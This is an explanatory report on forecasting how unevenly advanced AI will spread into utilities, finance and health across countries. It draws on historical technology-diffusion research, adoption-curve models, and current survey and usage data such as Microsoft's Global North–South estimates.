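# Forecasting how unevenly advanced AI will spread into utilities, finance and health across countries

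## What is being forecast

Technology diffusion is the spread of a technology among and within countries after its first use anywhere. It takes time, and poorer countries have usually adopted new technologies later and used them less. Economists have traced this spread for ships, tractors, telephones and many other inventions, and forecasters now apply their methods to artificial intelligence. The forecasts covered here concern advanced AI in electricity and water, banking and payments, and health care. They estimate when it will arrive in each country, how heavily people there will use it and how much they will let it decide.

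### Two countries that both "have AI"

Health ministries in two countries could both truthfully say that their hospitals use AI, even if they use it to very different extents. In one country, a few doctors might occasionally ask a chatbot a question, perhaps without their managers knowing. In the other, software might read every scan a hospital takes.

Both situations have real counterparts. Of 1,005 British family doctors who answered a survey in January 2025, 25% used generative AI in clinical practice and 85% had had no encouragement from their employer to do so, according to *General practitioners' adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice*. At the Mater hospital in Dublin, software goes through every head scan looking for bleeding, every chest scan looking for clots and every bone X-ray looking for breaks, as the BBC's *Can AI help modernise Ireland's healthcare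 system?* describes. (Ireland as a whole is not the second country. The Mater is among the first hospitals there to use AI across its radiology department.)

In a survey of ministries, the World Health Organization's European office counted 32 of 50 countries as "already using" AI-assisted diagnostics (*Is your doctor's AI safe?*, 2025). *AI integration in healthcare* (Dell'Anna and Yilmaz, 2025) breaks down the same survey by country. France and Sweden had used such tools for two years and planned to continue, Britain and Italy used them informally in a few facilities, and Spain and Poland were still running trials.

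Economists separate "having AI" into several quantities. The *adoption lag* is the number of years between a technology's invention and its first real use in a given country. *Intensity of use* is how much of the technology a country uses, relative to the size of its economy, once it has arrived. For older technologies, the measure might be telephones installed or kilowatt-hours of electricity. For AI in hospitals, a workable proxy is the share of scans or visits that involve it. The *ceiling* is the level at which adoption in a country or sector eventually stops rising.

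The date an AI tool arrives doesn't show how much people use it. Penda Health, a chain of 16 private clinics around Nairobi, added a button to its electronic records that sends the notes of the current visit to GPT-4, a general-purpose language model, and returns advice. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) tracked its use from February to October 2024. Although the button was available throughout, the share of visits in which clinicians pressed it rose from 4% to 47%. Clinicians also tended to skip it when a case looked familiar, which suggests that use of a tool they must choose to consult may level off well short of every visit.

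*Complements* are the things a technology needs to be useful. Cars need roads, fuel stations and mechanics. According to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, AI needs reliable infrastructure, good schools, strong institutions and data in local languages. Even a single hospital can have the complements for one use of AI and lack them for another. Ireland has kept its hospital scans in a central digital archive since 2008, so the Mater hospital can run software over all of them. But most Irish hospitals still keep medical notes and heart traces on paper, and the radiologist who brought AI to the Mater expects this to "severely delay" its use on anything other than images.

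### The S-shaped curve

The share of potential users who have adopted a technology usually rises slowly at first, then faster, then levels off near a ceiling. Zvi Griliches's classic study *Hybrid Corn* (1957) fitted such curves to the spread of hybrid maize seed across American states and farming districts, and found that three numbers were enough to summarise each place: when the spread began, how fast it went and where it stopped.

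The curve he used is the logistic. As Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, set it out (with different letters), the share of adopters at time *t* is

Y(t) = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

where K is the ceiling, b the speed, and a fixes the curve's position in time. Adoption reaches half the ceiling at t = −a/b, and growth is fastest at that moment. Getting from 12% to 88% of the ceiling takes about 4/b years, so a speed of 1 means four years and a speed of 0.5 means eight.

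In an invented example, Country A has a ceiling of 95%, a speed of 1 and its midpoint in year 5, while Country B has a ceiling of 40%, a speed of 0.5 and its midpoint in year 10.

| Year | Country A: share of hospitals using the tool | Country B | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0% | 0 |
| 5 | 48% | 3% | 44 |
| 10 | 94% | 20% | 74 |
| 15 | 95% | 37% | 58 |
| 20 | 95% | 40% | 55 |

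The gap widens, then narrows to 55 points and stays there. The 74-point gap in year 10 was partly due to delay, which disappears over time, and the 55 points that remain are due to a difference in adoption ceilings.

The early part of the curve contains almost no information about the ceiling. Long before the midpoint, the 1 in the denominator is negligible, and the formula shrinks to roughly K·e^(a + bt). K and a then matter only through their product K·e^a, so a high ceiling with a late start fits the data about as well as a low ceiling with an early one. At a speed of 0.5, a country on its way to 90% looks nearly the same in its first years as a country on its way to 45% that started 1.4 years sooner. Where AI use is still low, forecasters therefore have to estimate the ceiling from something other than the country's own figures.

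Profitability set the ceiling on adoption of hybrid maize. Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, reported that by 1959 farmers in most of the Corn Belt planted close to 100% of their maize acreage with hybrids, while the share in the western parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota had levelled off at 30 to 60%. Yields in those western areas were so low and erratic that the seed was profitable only on better or irrigated land. Griliches also warned that ceilings move when the product or its market improves.

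His explanation of the late starters is relevant to AI. Parts of Iowa reached 10% hybrid acreage in 1936, and parts of Alabama only after 1948. Breeders had to develop hybrids separately for each locality, and good ones for the South barely existed before the mid-1940s, so Alabama started late because it lacked suitable seed, not because its farmers were slow. Penda's engineers had a similar problem on a smaller scale, and the most important guardrails they wrote for their tool were those that fitted it to the local context.

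The S-curve counts adopters but ignores how much each of them uses a technology. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that technologies no longer followed the logistic shape once they measured intensity of use as well. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, therefore plot the amount of a technology in use relative to the economy. A later arrival shifts a country's curve to the right, and a lower intensity shifts it down. Both kinds of curve are useful for AI. The share of hospitals with any AI can plausibly follow an S-curve, but there is much less reason to expect the volume of work they give it to do so.

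### Advanced AI and critical services

"Advanced AI" means general-purpose models, and the agents built on them, near the best available at the time. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The chatbot on a British doctor's screen may well meet that definition, but the Mater's fracture detector doesn't, because it does only one job. A country can therefore use AI more thoroughly than another while using less advanced AI, so combining the two technologies in one forecast will give muddled results.

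"Near the best available at the time" also means that the standard rises as AI improves. Comin and Mestieri treat a technology as a series of vintages, each more productive than the last, and measure a country's lag by the age of the newest vintage in use there. A few years' difference in vintage was tolerable for tractors, but for AI models it is a large difference in ability. A clinic that installed GPT-4 in 2024 and never replaced it still has general-purpose AI, but it falls further behind the best models every month.

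A critical sector is a service whose failure quickly harms many people. In 2021 a ransomware attack shut down the Irish health system's entire network, and when a computer system failed at the Mater hospital in July 2024, the hospital postponed operations and urged people to stay away from its emergency department. A payments failure can leave people unable to buy food within hours. Health care and finance also depend on electricity and water. Hospitals, banks and AI systems all stop without power, so utilities are both a sector where AI may spread and a requirement for its spread into any other.

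### Three depths of use

Intensity is about how often people use AI. *Depth of use* is about what happens to its output.

At the shallowest level, AI assists staff, who ask it questions and choose whether to use the answers, as with Penda's button. At the next level, AI is built into decisions that people approve. For example, every loan application reaches the officer with a recommended answer, or AI proposes every change to a power grid and an engineer signs off on it. At the deepest level, AI acts without approval of each case. It blocks card payments or places trades, while people watch the overall results and step in when something looks wrong.

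Medicine has an official scheme close to this one. The American Medical Association's *CPT Appendix S*, which guides the wording of American codes for medical services, sorts software into assistive, augmentative and autonomous, and the panel in charge revised it in May 2026. Assistive software supplies data that a physician must interpret. Augmentative software produces something new, such as a risk score. Autonomous software reaches its own interpretation and is divided into three levels. At Level I, a physician must accept or reject each recommendation. At Level II, the software must give a physician a reasonable chance to stop an action before it goes ahead. At Level III, the software starts the action itself and continues unless somebody intervenes. Counting products labelled "autonomous" would therefore mix two depths, decisions that people approve and actions that go ahead unless someone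 stops them.

Estimates of how far AI has spread in finance depend heavily on the depth of use being measured. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) presents a survey the Bank ran with the Financial Conduct Authority, Britain's markets regulator. Jakubowski's *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (2026) reports the survey's headline figure of 86% adoption. An article on a Chinese news site, 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), reports from the same survey that 80% of responding firms had deployed AI agents and 2% gave them high autonomy.

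The 2026 figure of 2% is a share of firms. The 2024 edition also had a 2% figure, but according to The Stack it was the share of AI uses that involved fully autonomous decision-making, so the two can't be compared.

### What a good forecast question looks like

A forecaster therefore has to name the technology, the sector, the country, the depth and the date. Changing any of them can change the answer greatly, as it does between 80% and 2%, or between year 5 and year 20 in the table above. It also helps to name a threshold and the source that will be used to resolve the forecast.

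The question "Will developing countries adopt AI in health care by 2030?" is badly formed. On a loose reading, the answer was already yes in 2024, because 16 clinics around Nairobi were using AI. On a strict reading, which requires AI in most consultations in most developing countries, the answer could be no for a long time. Two people who agree about everything that will happen could answer 99% and 5% because they read the question differently.

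A better one:

> If the next Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority survey of AI in UK financial services is published by 31 December 2028, will at least 10% of responding firms report giving AI agents high autonomy?

The question is fully specified and can be settled with a single published number, but it has weaknesses. About 100 firms completed the 2026 questionnaire, so a handful could swing the result, and their answers were self-reported. "High autonomy" depends on the survey's definition. The wording may also change between editions. A Brookings (2026) briefing on AI adoption notes that in November 2025 the US Census Bureau stopped asking firms whether they used AI in producing goods or services and began asking about any business function. Forecasts tied to the old wording could no longer be checked against new data, so a careful question includes a rule for that case, usually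 that the question is void.

Comparing countries is harder still. Asking how many years after Britain another country will pass 10% requires running the same survey there, but Brookings found no consistent definition of "AI adoption" across national figures. Some surveys count any use of AI, while others count only its use in producing goods or services.

### Who is asking

Development economists care most about intensity and ceilings because of how countries' incomes diverged in the twentieth century. Comin and Mestieri attribute that divergence more to differences in how much countries used new technologies than to differences in when they got them. The World Bank hopes to prevent AI from widening the gap again. For a finance ministry with a limited budget, the useful forecast identifies which complement is holding adoption down, since paying for AI licences does little for a clinic without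 reliable power.

AI forecasters want probabilities and dates that can be checked against later events. Governments have started to use such work. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, drew on scenarios and forecasts from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute.

Regulators mostly ask about the depth of AI use. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has examined how markets behave when many AI agents respond to similar information, and warned that increasingly autonomous systems could amplify volatility and liquidity pressures, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The number of bank employees with a chatbot has almost no bearing on that risk. Health authorities have a more basic concern about who is responsible for mistakes. Fewer than one in ten of the countries that WHO/Europe surveyed had liability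 standards for AI in health.

Safety researchers study misuse of the most capable AI systems and loss of control over them, so they need to know where advanced AI can already act inside essential services. They also have reason to care about the countries that have adopted the least AI, because attackers can use AI against a water utility that uses none.

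## How late technologies reached different countries and how much they were used

The usual benchmark for AI's spread comes from two papers. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated that 15 technologies reached 166 countries an average of 45 years after invention. Comin and Mestieri (2018) extended the set to 25 technologies and also estimated how intensively each country used a technology after it arrived. They found that the gap between rich and poor countries has narrowed in how soon they get new technologies but widened in how much they use them.

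### The records

Both papers rely on records that Comin and Hobijn compiled. Their Cross-country Historical Adoption of Technology (CHAT) data set covers 104 technologies in 161 countries over about 200 years. Some of its series measure what people made with a technology, such as tonnes of steel from electric arc furnaces, while others count machines, such as computers.

CHAT is missing a lot of data, so Comin and Mestieri kept only the 25 technologies with data for both poor and rich countries and for the early years of use. These run from the mechanical spindle (1779) to the internet (1983) and include railways, telephones, electricity, tractors, fertiliser and heart surgery. The sample has 1,841 country-technology pairs across 139 countries, but only nine countries have data on all 25 technologies. Throughout, Comin and Mestieri compare countries against a group of 17 that they call "Western",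 following the economic historian Angus Maddison, though it includes Japan.

### Dating an arrival from the shape of a curve

Comin and Hobijn found a way to measure a country's adoption lag for telephones even when its statistics start later than its telephones did. In such cases, using the first year in which the country reported any telephones would overstate the lag.

In the model, a country that has just started using a technology gains a lot from each additional version of it because it has so few. Decades later, one more version makes little difference. Use therefore grows fast at first and then slows to a steady pace, so how quickly growth is slowing shows how recently a country started, even if nobody recorded the date. Suppose telephone use in two countries grows equally fast this year, but growth is dropping quickly in one and hardly at all in the other. The country with the sharp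 drop started more recently.

The method needs data from the bend in the curve, because many different arrival dates fit equally well when the records cover only the later, steady stretch.

### The equation

For one country and one technology, Comin and Mestieri estimate:

y_τ = β₀ + β₁ + y + β₂t + β₃[(μ − 1) ln(t − D − τ) − (1 − α)(y − l)] + ε

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| y_τ | Log of what the country produces with the technology in year t, such as kilowatt-hours |
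| t | The calendar year |
| τ | The technology's year of invention |
| D | The country's adoption lag for this technology, in years |
| y | Log of the country's total output |
| l | Log of its labour, so that y − l is the log of output per worker |
| β₀ | Whatever raises or lowers the use of every technology at once, such as general efficiency |
| β₁ | The country's own level for this one technology |
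| β₂ | The pace at which the technology itself improves |
| β₃ | How strongly use responds to cost: the percentage rise in use when the technology's services get 1% cheaper |
| μ | How poorly one version of the technology substitutes for another, set at 1.3 |
| α | The share of costs that goes on equipment, set at 0.3, which leaves 0.7 for labour |
| ε | Error |

The term y accounts for bigger economies using more of everything. The square bracket covers cost. Its first part grows with t − D − τ, the number of years since the technology reached the country, because more versions become available over time and let the country get more out of each worker and machine. The second part subtracts a term for high wages, which make any service more expensive to produce.

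A country whose lag is ten years longer reaches every level of use ten years later, so its curve moves to the right. A lower β₁ shifts the curve down by the same amount in every year.

Getting from β₁ to an intensity estimate takes one more step:

ln I = (β₁ − β₁ᵂ)/β₃ + (γ/2)(D − Dᵂ)

Here I is intensity, W marks the Western average, and γ is the yearly improvement from one version to the next, which they put at 0.7%. The last term adds back what a country loses just by starting late. I is 1 for an average Western country.

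Comin and Mestieri first fitted the equation to the United States, Britain and France, which have the longest and most reliable series, to estimate β₂ and β₃ for each technology. They then held those values fixed and estimated the remaining parameters, about 2,500 in total, for all countries together. They didn't have enough data to give each country its own β₀, so they estimated one value per decade for Western countries and another for all other countries.

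### Electricity as an example

Comin and Mestieri date electricity from 1882 and have usable estimates of its arrival lag for 75 countries. The average lag is 47 years. The lag is 16 years at the tenth percentile, which means electricity arrived in 1898, and 71 years at the ninetieth, which means it arrived in 1953.

Suppose three countries have the same income. Country A gets electricity in 1898 and uses it as intensively as the West. Country B uses it just as intensively but doesn't get it until 1953. Country C gets it in 1898 but uses it at only 23% of the Western level (−1.49 in logs), which is the tenth percentile of intensity for electricity.

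By 1960, A has had electricity for 62 years and B for seven. In the model, B's log productivity from electricity is lower than A's by 0.3 × ln(62/7) because B uses fewer versions of the technology, and by another 0.0035 × 55 because the versions it uses are older. The total gap is 0.85, so B gets 43% as much productivity from electricity as A does.

| Year | B (55 years later, Western intensity) as a share of A | C (same start, low intensity) as a share of A |
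|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 43% | 23% |
| 1980 | 59% | 23% |
| 2000 | 65% | 23% |

Country B's position improves a good deal over time, while country C's does not improve at all. In 1960 a visitor could easily have thought both countries were simply behind.

The percentages measure how productive the technology is in a country, not how many kilowatt-hours it uses or produces. Demand responds strongly to cost in this model, so a 1% lower intensity means about 4.6% less output from the technology, other things equal. When Comin and Mestieri write that a country's intensity is half the Western level, the shortfall in physical units can be well over half.

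### Lags shrank and gaps in use grew

The average adoption lag fell over the two centuries. Spindles took 130 years to reach the average country in the sample, steam and motor ships 110, telephones 49 and cars 36. Personal computers took 14 years and the internet six. Across all 25 technologies, the average lag is 42 years.

Adoption lags shrank fastest in the countries that started furthest behind. Comin and Mestieri fitted a trend to the lags and found that, for each year later a technology was invented, the lag was 0.76% shorter in Western countries and 1.06% shorter elsewhere. They fitted a similar trend to intensity of use, which fell by 0.5% a year outside the West. The table shows what these trends imply for inventions from three different years.

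| Year of invention | Western lag | Lag elsewhere | Difference | Intensity elsewhere, relative to the West |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 37 years | 79 years | 42 years | 55% |
| 1900 | 20 years | 34 years | 14 years | 37% |
| 1983 | 11 years | 14 years | 3 years | 24% |

Non-Western countries once adopted new technologies four decades later than Western ones. That gap shrank to about three years, but how intensively they used the technologies, relative to Western countries, more than halved. Comin's *The Evolution of Technology Diffusion and the Great Divergence* puts internet penetration in the median non-Western country at about a third of the Western level.

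Non-Western countries use technologies at about 36% of Western intensity, based on the estimates in Comin and Mestieri. The paper's most quoted figure, 47%, is too high for these countries because it averages all 1,189 usable estimates, including 306 for Western countries, which average 100% by construction. Fink and colleagues re-estimated the model in 2026 with 31 technologies, and their headline figure of 53% has the same problem. Their average for developing countries alone is 44%.

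How long a technology takes to reach a country depends more on the technology than on the country. In the 2008 manuscript of their paper, Comin and Hobijn attributed 54% of the variation in these lags to differences between technologies and 18% to differences between countries. Fink and colleagues similarly found that technology alone accounts for 58% of the variation and country alone for 28%. The first question in forecasting an arrival date is therefore which past technologies the new one resembles.

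Countries that adopt technologies late can narrow the gap, however. Comin and Hobijn found that Japan's rise between the mid-nineteenth and mid-twentieth centuries and the rise of the East Asian "Tigers" after the Second World War both coincided with a big fall in their adoption lags relative to other industrial countries.

According to the World Bank, steam engines took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries, electricity 40 and the internet 20. Comin and Mestieri also find that the lag shrank, but their average is 47 years for electricity, with rich countries included, and six for the internet. The Bank's 20 years for the internet looks far too long if "reach" means the first few users, but it is more plausible as the time before a noticeable share of people got online. The Bank's main messages don't define the term, so the three figures are best used as a rough illustration and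 not in calculations.

### How much of the income gap this accounts for

In 1820 the average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that in the rest of the world, and by 2000 it was 7.2 times. Comin and Mestieri tried to work out how much of this widening their two trends could produce.

They built a simulated world with two economies, Western and non-Western. In both, the best available technology improves by 0.2% a year until 1765, the year they give for James Watt's steam engine, and by 2% a year afterwards. The two economies differ only in how late they adopt technologies and how intensively they use them, which follow the trends above. Growth takes off around 1830 in the simulated West and around 1870 elsewhere. By 2000 the simulated income gap has grown by a factor of 2.95. The real gap grew by a factor of 3.9, so technology diffusion accounts for about 75% of the increase.

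To separate the two causes, they reran the simulation with one of them frozen:

- With the intensity gap held at its pre-industrial size, the income gap grew by 16% up to 1900, compared with 32% in the full simulation. Lags therefore account for about half of the nineteenth century's divergence. But by 2000 the gap was almost back to its 1820 level, because poor countries were catching up on lags.
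- With lags held at their pre-industrial length and intensity allowed to diverge, the income gap grew by a factor of 3.5 by 2000, which is more than in the full simulation.

The twentieth-century divergence thus comes from differences in how much countries used technologies, and falling adoption lags worked against it. One can't neatly split the 75% into a share for each cause, because the two had opposite effects for much of the period.

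The 75% estimate depends on the assumptions. Comin and Mestieri's 2013 version put it at 80%. If demand for technology rises faster than income, as it seems to, the figure is 67%. Under other models of technical progress, the gap grows by a factor of 2.5 to 3.3. Comin and Hobijn looked only at the timing of adoption and attributed at least 25% of today's income differences to that timing.

These are accounting exercises. Comin and Mestieri define intensity as everything specific to a country and a technology that the rest of the equation doesn't pick up, so distorting taxes, missing roads or a lack of credit would all lower it. They say they don't explain why intensity diverged. Shallow use of technology may have made countries poor, or whatever made them poor may also have made their use of technology shallow, and a simulation like this would look much the same either way.

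### Weak points

**The sample contains only successful technologies**, because nobody compiles two centuries of statistics on one that failed. Comin and Mestieri assume that their 25 technologies are representative of everything invented in the period, but they have no way to check. Their averages therefore apply to technologies that eventually mattered almost everywhere, and don't help a forecaster estimate the chance that a particular AI product will fail.

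The averages also leave out some countries. The average lag for heart surgery is based on 16 countries and the one for the internet on 42. Countries that keep good statistics probably adopt technologies sooner than those that don't, so the true average lags are probably longer.

Comin and Hobijn released CHAT in 2009, so it can't show a 50-year lag for a technology from 1983. Countries that would take 50 years hadn't adopted it yet and so don't appear. This must explain some of the fall in lags for computers and the internet. It can't explain all of it, because lags had already fallen from 110 years for ships to 36 for cars, and both had been around for most of a century or longer by 2009. Comin and Hobijn also found that the acceleration ran through the whole two centuries and began long before digital technology.

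**Invention dates are a judgement call.** Comin and Mestieri date synthetic fibres from 1931 and find an average lag of 29 years, while Fink and colleagues date them from 1924 and find 37. The arrival dates are almost the same (1960 and 1961), so nearly all of the difference comes from the invention date. Fink and colleagues date electric cars from a 1973 General Motors prototype, although electric cars were on the road before the First World War. Mail is dated from 1840, although it is much older. Changing an invention date shifts every country's lag by the same number of years, so it affects averages and trends but not comparisons between countries. The problem is serious for AI, which could be dated from the 1950s or from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

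**Estimating adoption lags from a curve often fails.** Comin and Mestieri could use only 65% of their estimates. They discarded the rest because the lag was too imprecise or implied that a country had adopted a technology well before it was invented. They allowed some margin for error, so some negative lags remained. For mail, a tenth of the countries have lags of −5 years or less, which implies adoption at least five years before invention. Fink and colleagues kept 57% of their estimates overall, but they could date the telephone in only 49 of 139 countries and fertiliser in only 20 of 117.

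The method also assumes that the curve bends in the same way everywhere. Comin and Mestieri tested this by letting the bend differ between countries, and in 94% of cases they couldn't reject the hypothesis that it was the same. Lags estimated with this flexibility had a correlation above 0.9 with the originals. The assumption looks reasonable for the pairs that passed the first filter, but it remains untested for the third of pairs that didn't.

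**Intensity partly reflects income.** As people get richer, they seem to spend a larger share of their income on technology. Comin and Mestieri's main equation instead assumes that a 1% larger economy uses 1% more technology. When they dropped this assumption, they found that a 1% larger economy uses between 1.6% and 2% more, so some of the low intensity they had measured was due to low income. The correction barely changed the trend, with intensity outside the West falling by 0.44% a year instead of 0.5%. It fell by at least 0.37% a year in all their alternative specifications.

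A technology's year of invention is a weaker guide to how intensively countries will use it than to how late it will reach them. Year of invention explains about 45% of the variation in lags across all countries and technologies in Fink and colleagues' data, but only 11% of the variation in intensity outside the West in Comin and Mestieri's. Newer technologies have bigger gaps in intensity on average, but there are many exceptions. Among fairly recent technologies, non-Western countries did well with kidney transplants and badly with oxygen furnaces for steelmaking.

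### Has the gap in use started to close?

Fink and colleagues added electric cars, solar power, wind power and three generations of mobile networks to the CHAT dataset. They found that for technologies invented before 1990, developing countries' intensity of use relative to advanced economies fell by 0.29% with each later year of invention, rather than by 0.5%. For technologies invented after 1990, it rose by 1.2% with each later year. They estimate relative intensity at 110% for 2G networks, 98% for 3G and 135% for 4G, and call this compelling evidence of leapfrogging, which means adopting a new technology without first using the older one it replaces.

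But those three mobile networks are the only post-1990 technologies in their data, and the researchers had to discard the 2G estimates for all but 23 of 110 countries. The series also count everyone who lives within range of a signal, whether or not they own a phone. For cellphones, Fink and colleagues estimate an intensity of 43%. It seems that the networks have spread evenly but their use hasn't.

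Their better evidence is on renewable energy, where the data measure electricity actually generated. Intensity relative to advanced economies is about 99% for wind and 81% for solar. Even here the samples are small, at 32 and 35 countries. In the World Intellectual Property Organization's 2026 report, Fink and colleagues warn that the narrowing may have to do with these particular technologies, which are cheap and easy to scale up.

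Kenny and Yang (2022), in *Technology and Development*, came to a more optimistic view. They updated CHAT and looked mainly at use per person. They found strong convergence between countries for technologies that people consume, and slower, partial convergence for technologies used in production. This doesn't necessarily contradict Comin and Mestieri. The gap in per-person use of a single technology can narrow over time, whereas Comin and Mestieri compare the gap for one technology with the gap for the next, after allowing for income. The distinction between consumption and production is useful for AI in critical services. A chatbot on a phone is a consumer technology, but software that runs a power grid is used in production, where convergence has been weaker.

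### Why use stays shallow

Comin and Mestieri found little support for the obvious explanations of the widening gap in technology use between rich and poor countries. Poor countries lack capital, but how much capital a technology needs is unrelated to when it was invented. Railways and cellphone networks need a lot, while spindles and personal computers need less. Geography hasn't changed in 200 years, so it can't explain a gap that grew. The quality of institutions has converged, which should have narrowed the gap.

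Comin suggests that countries use technologies to different degrees because they differ in know-how. A company has to understand a technology before it can tell whether the technology would help, and people mostly gain that understanding by working with its predecessor. Schools also teach what local employers already use. An early lead therefore grows over time, and faster invention makes it grow faster. Comin concludes that leapfrogging is rare, because a company that skips a step misses what it would have learned there. Mobile money, which took off in places with few bank branches, is the standard counterexample. The know-how explanation is plausible, but Comin offers it as a conjecture, and national statistics can't settle it. In Comin and Mestieri's model, a country's intensity of use is low if few producers use a technology or if each of them uses little of it, and the totals in the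 CHAT dataset don't distinguish between the two.

Firm-level surveys can distinguish having a technology from using it widely. Xavier Cirera, Diego Comin, Marcio Cruz and Kyungmin Lee asked companies in Vietnam, Senegal and the Brazilian state of Ceará how they carried out tasks such as keeping accounts or managing stock. For each task, they recorded the most advanced method a company had and the one it used most. They found that the sophistication of methods varied more between tasks within the same company than between companies, and more between companies than between the places surveyed. A firm may do its accounts with modern software but track its stock in a notebook. A survey that asks whether firms use computers would count this firm as an adopter, so part of the shallow use that Comin and Mestieri observe in aggregate data occurs within firms that have already adopted the technology.

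The same four economists have since written a paper on what earlier digital technologies imply for AI, which the World Bank lists among the background research for its 2026 report. The report's findings fit the know-how explanation fairly well. The main reasons companies give for not adopting AI are a lack of knowledge and high costs. The World Bank also found that gaps in adoption are wider for more complex uses of AI, and between small and large firms. A firm's existing capabilities, and whether it was already innovating, predict both whether it uses AI and how sophisticated that use will be.

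## How unevenly AI is used across countries today

No one has yet compiled a record of AI use like the one CHAT holds for telephones and tractors. Several organisations publish partial counts of people who use chatbots, conversations with one company's model, visits to websites, or firms that report using AI. Rich countries lead on all of these counts, but the size of the lead varies widely. Microsoft estimates that working-age people in rich countries are about 1.8 times as likely to use generative AI as those elsewhere. Danish companies are about eight times as likely to use AI as Romanian ones.

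### Counting people

Microsoft publishes the most widely quoted estimates of the share of people aged 15 to 64 in each country who used a generative AI product during a given period. It starts from anonymised usage records that it collects itself, according to its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). Because people with Microsoft software on their devices don't represent the whole population, it then adjusts for the market shares of operating systems and devices, internet access and population. The September 2026 edition covers 147 economies, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026).

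Microsoft groups countries into a Global North, roughly the rich industrial countries, and a Global South.

| Period | North | South | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

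The first three rows are Microsoft's published figures. The last row comes from press coverage of the September edition, and the reports differ on the United Arab Emirates. 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), which has both regional figures, gives 70.1%, while البيان's *الإمارات تتصدر استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي التوليدي عالمياً بنسبة 73.3 %* (2026) and the Thai news site RYT9 (2026) give 73.3%. The Emirati figure for the previous quarter was 70.1%, so the Chinese site probably repeated an old number.

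Its figures for the North and South look sound, though. RYT9 also reports 28.8% for the North and a world average of 18.8%. The earlier rows and their world averages imply that the North has about a fifth of the world's working-age people, which would put the South at 16.2% or 16.3%.

AI use differs more between some neighbouring countries than between regions. It is 64.3% in Singapore and 13.4% in Thailand, a gap four times as wide as the one between North and South. The United States, which develops the strongest models, ranks only 21st, at 33.0%.

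### Points, ratios and years

Microsoft describes the divide as widening. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) reports that adoption grew nearly twice as fast in the North as in the South, and the company's next report puts it at more than twice as fast. Both comparisons are in percentage points. In the first quarter of 2026, adoption rose 2.8 points in the North and 1.3 in the South. Relative to each region's starting level, adoption grew 11% in the North and 9% in the South that quarter, and about 5% in both regions in the second quarter.

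The gap rose from 9.8 to 12.6 points in a little over a year, while the ratio barely moved, because use grew at about the same percentage rate in both regions but from a higher base in one. If use in both regions grew by 20% a year for two more years, the gap would reach 18 points and the ratio would still be 1.78. A forecast of whether the AI divide will narrow by 2028 therefore has to specify which measure it uses.

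The gap can also be put in years, by asking when the North was at the South's present level of 16.2%. Microsoft's regional series starts too late to show this, because the North was already at 22.9% in its first period. The answer has to come from extrapolating backwards, and it depends on the assumed path:

| Assumption about the North's earlier growth | When the North reached 16.2% | South's lag |
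|---|---|---|
| A straight line from zero at ChatGPT's release to 22.9% in early 2025 | Mid-2024 | 1.8 years |
| The same number of points a year as since early 2025 | End of 2023 | 2.4 years |
| The same percentage growth as since early 2025 | Mid-2023 | 2.8 years |

The lag is roughly two to three years. It can't be much longer, since ChatGPT came out only three and a half years before the latest figures.

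At its recent pace, the South would need about three years to reach today's Northern level if its percentage growth held, and four and a half if it kept adding the same number of points. These estimates are longer than the South's current lag of two to three years because the North was growing faster when it made the same gains.

The Global South might never catch up with the Global North in AI use, and it is too early to tell from Microsoft's figures where use will level off. The figures roughly fit a South that follows the North's path about three years late, but they also fit a South that started at the same time and will level off at 56% of the North's ceiling.

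### How far to trust the estimate

Microsoft counts anyone who used a generative AI product during the period, so a person who tried a chatbot once counts the same as one who works with it all day. It has also shortened the period from half a year to a quarter. This probably leaves out some occasional users and somewhat understates growth between late 2025 and early 2026.

The method is also weakest in countries where most people get online by phone, because Microsoft must infer phone users' habits from a smaller group that uses its software. That group is probably richer and more likely to work in offices than phone users as a whole, which would make the estimates of AI use in poor countries too high. If the records miss chatbots inside messaging apps, the estimates could instead be too low.

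Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) reports limited data coverage in Russia, Iran and parts of China. Russia and Iran are both on Microsoft's list of the fifteen economies where AI use is growing fastest, with rises of 25% and 31% since the first half of 2025, but their figures are less certain than the others on the list.

China affects the totals far more. It has nearly a billion working-age people, too many for it to be in a North with only a fifth of the world's working-age population, so it must make up nearly a quarter of the South. China's official internet statistics centre, CNNIC, counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, or 36.5% of the population. If Microsoft's figure for China is near the Southern average, replacing it with CNNIC's would raise the South's average by about five points and cut its gap with the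 North in early 2025 roughly in half.

That calculation overstates the correction, because surveys find more users than Microsoft does in some rich countries too. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that about 48% of Danes and 20% of Italians had used generative AI in 2025. Microsoft's estimates for the second half of that year are almost equal, at 28.7% for Denmark and 27.8% for Italy. Surveys can be wrong too, because people may misremember or not know that a product contains AI. But if two respectable methods differ this much for Denmark and Italy, where data are good, rankings of countries a few points apart mean very little.

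### Counting conversations and visits

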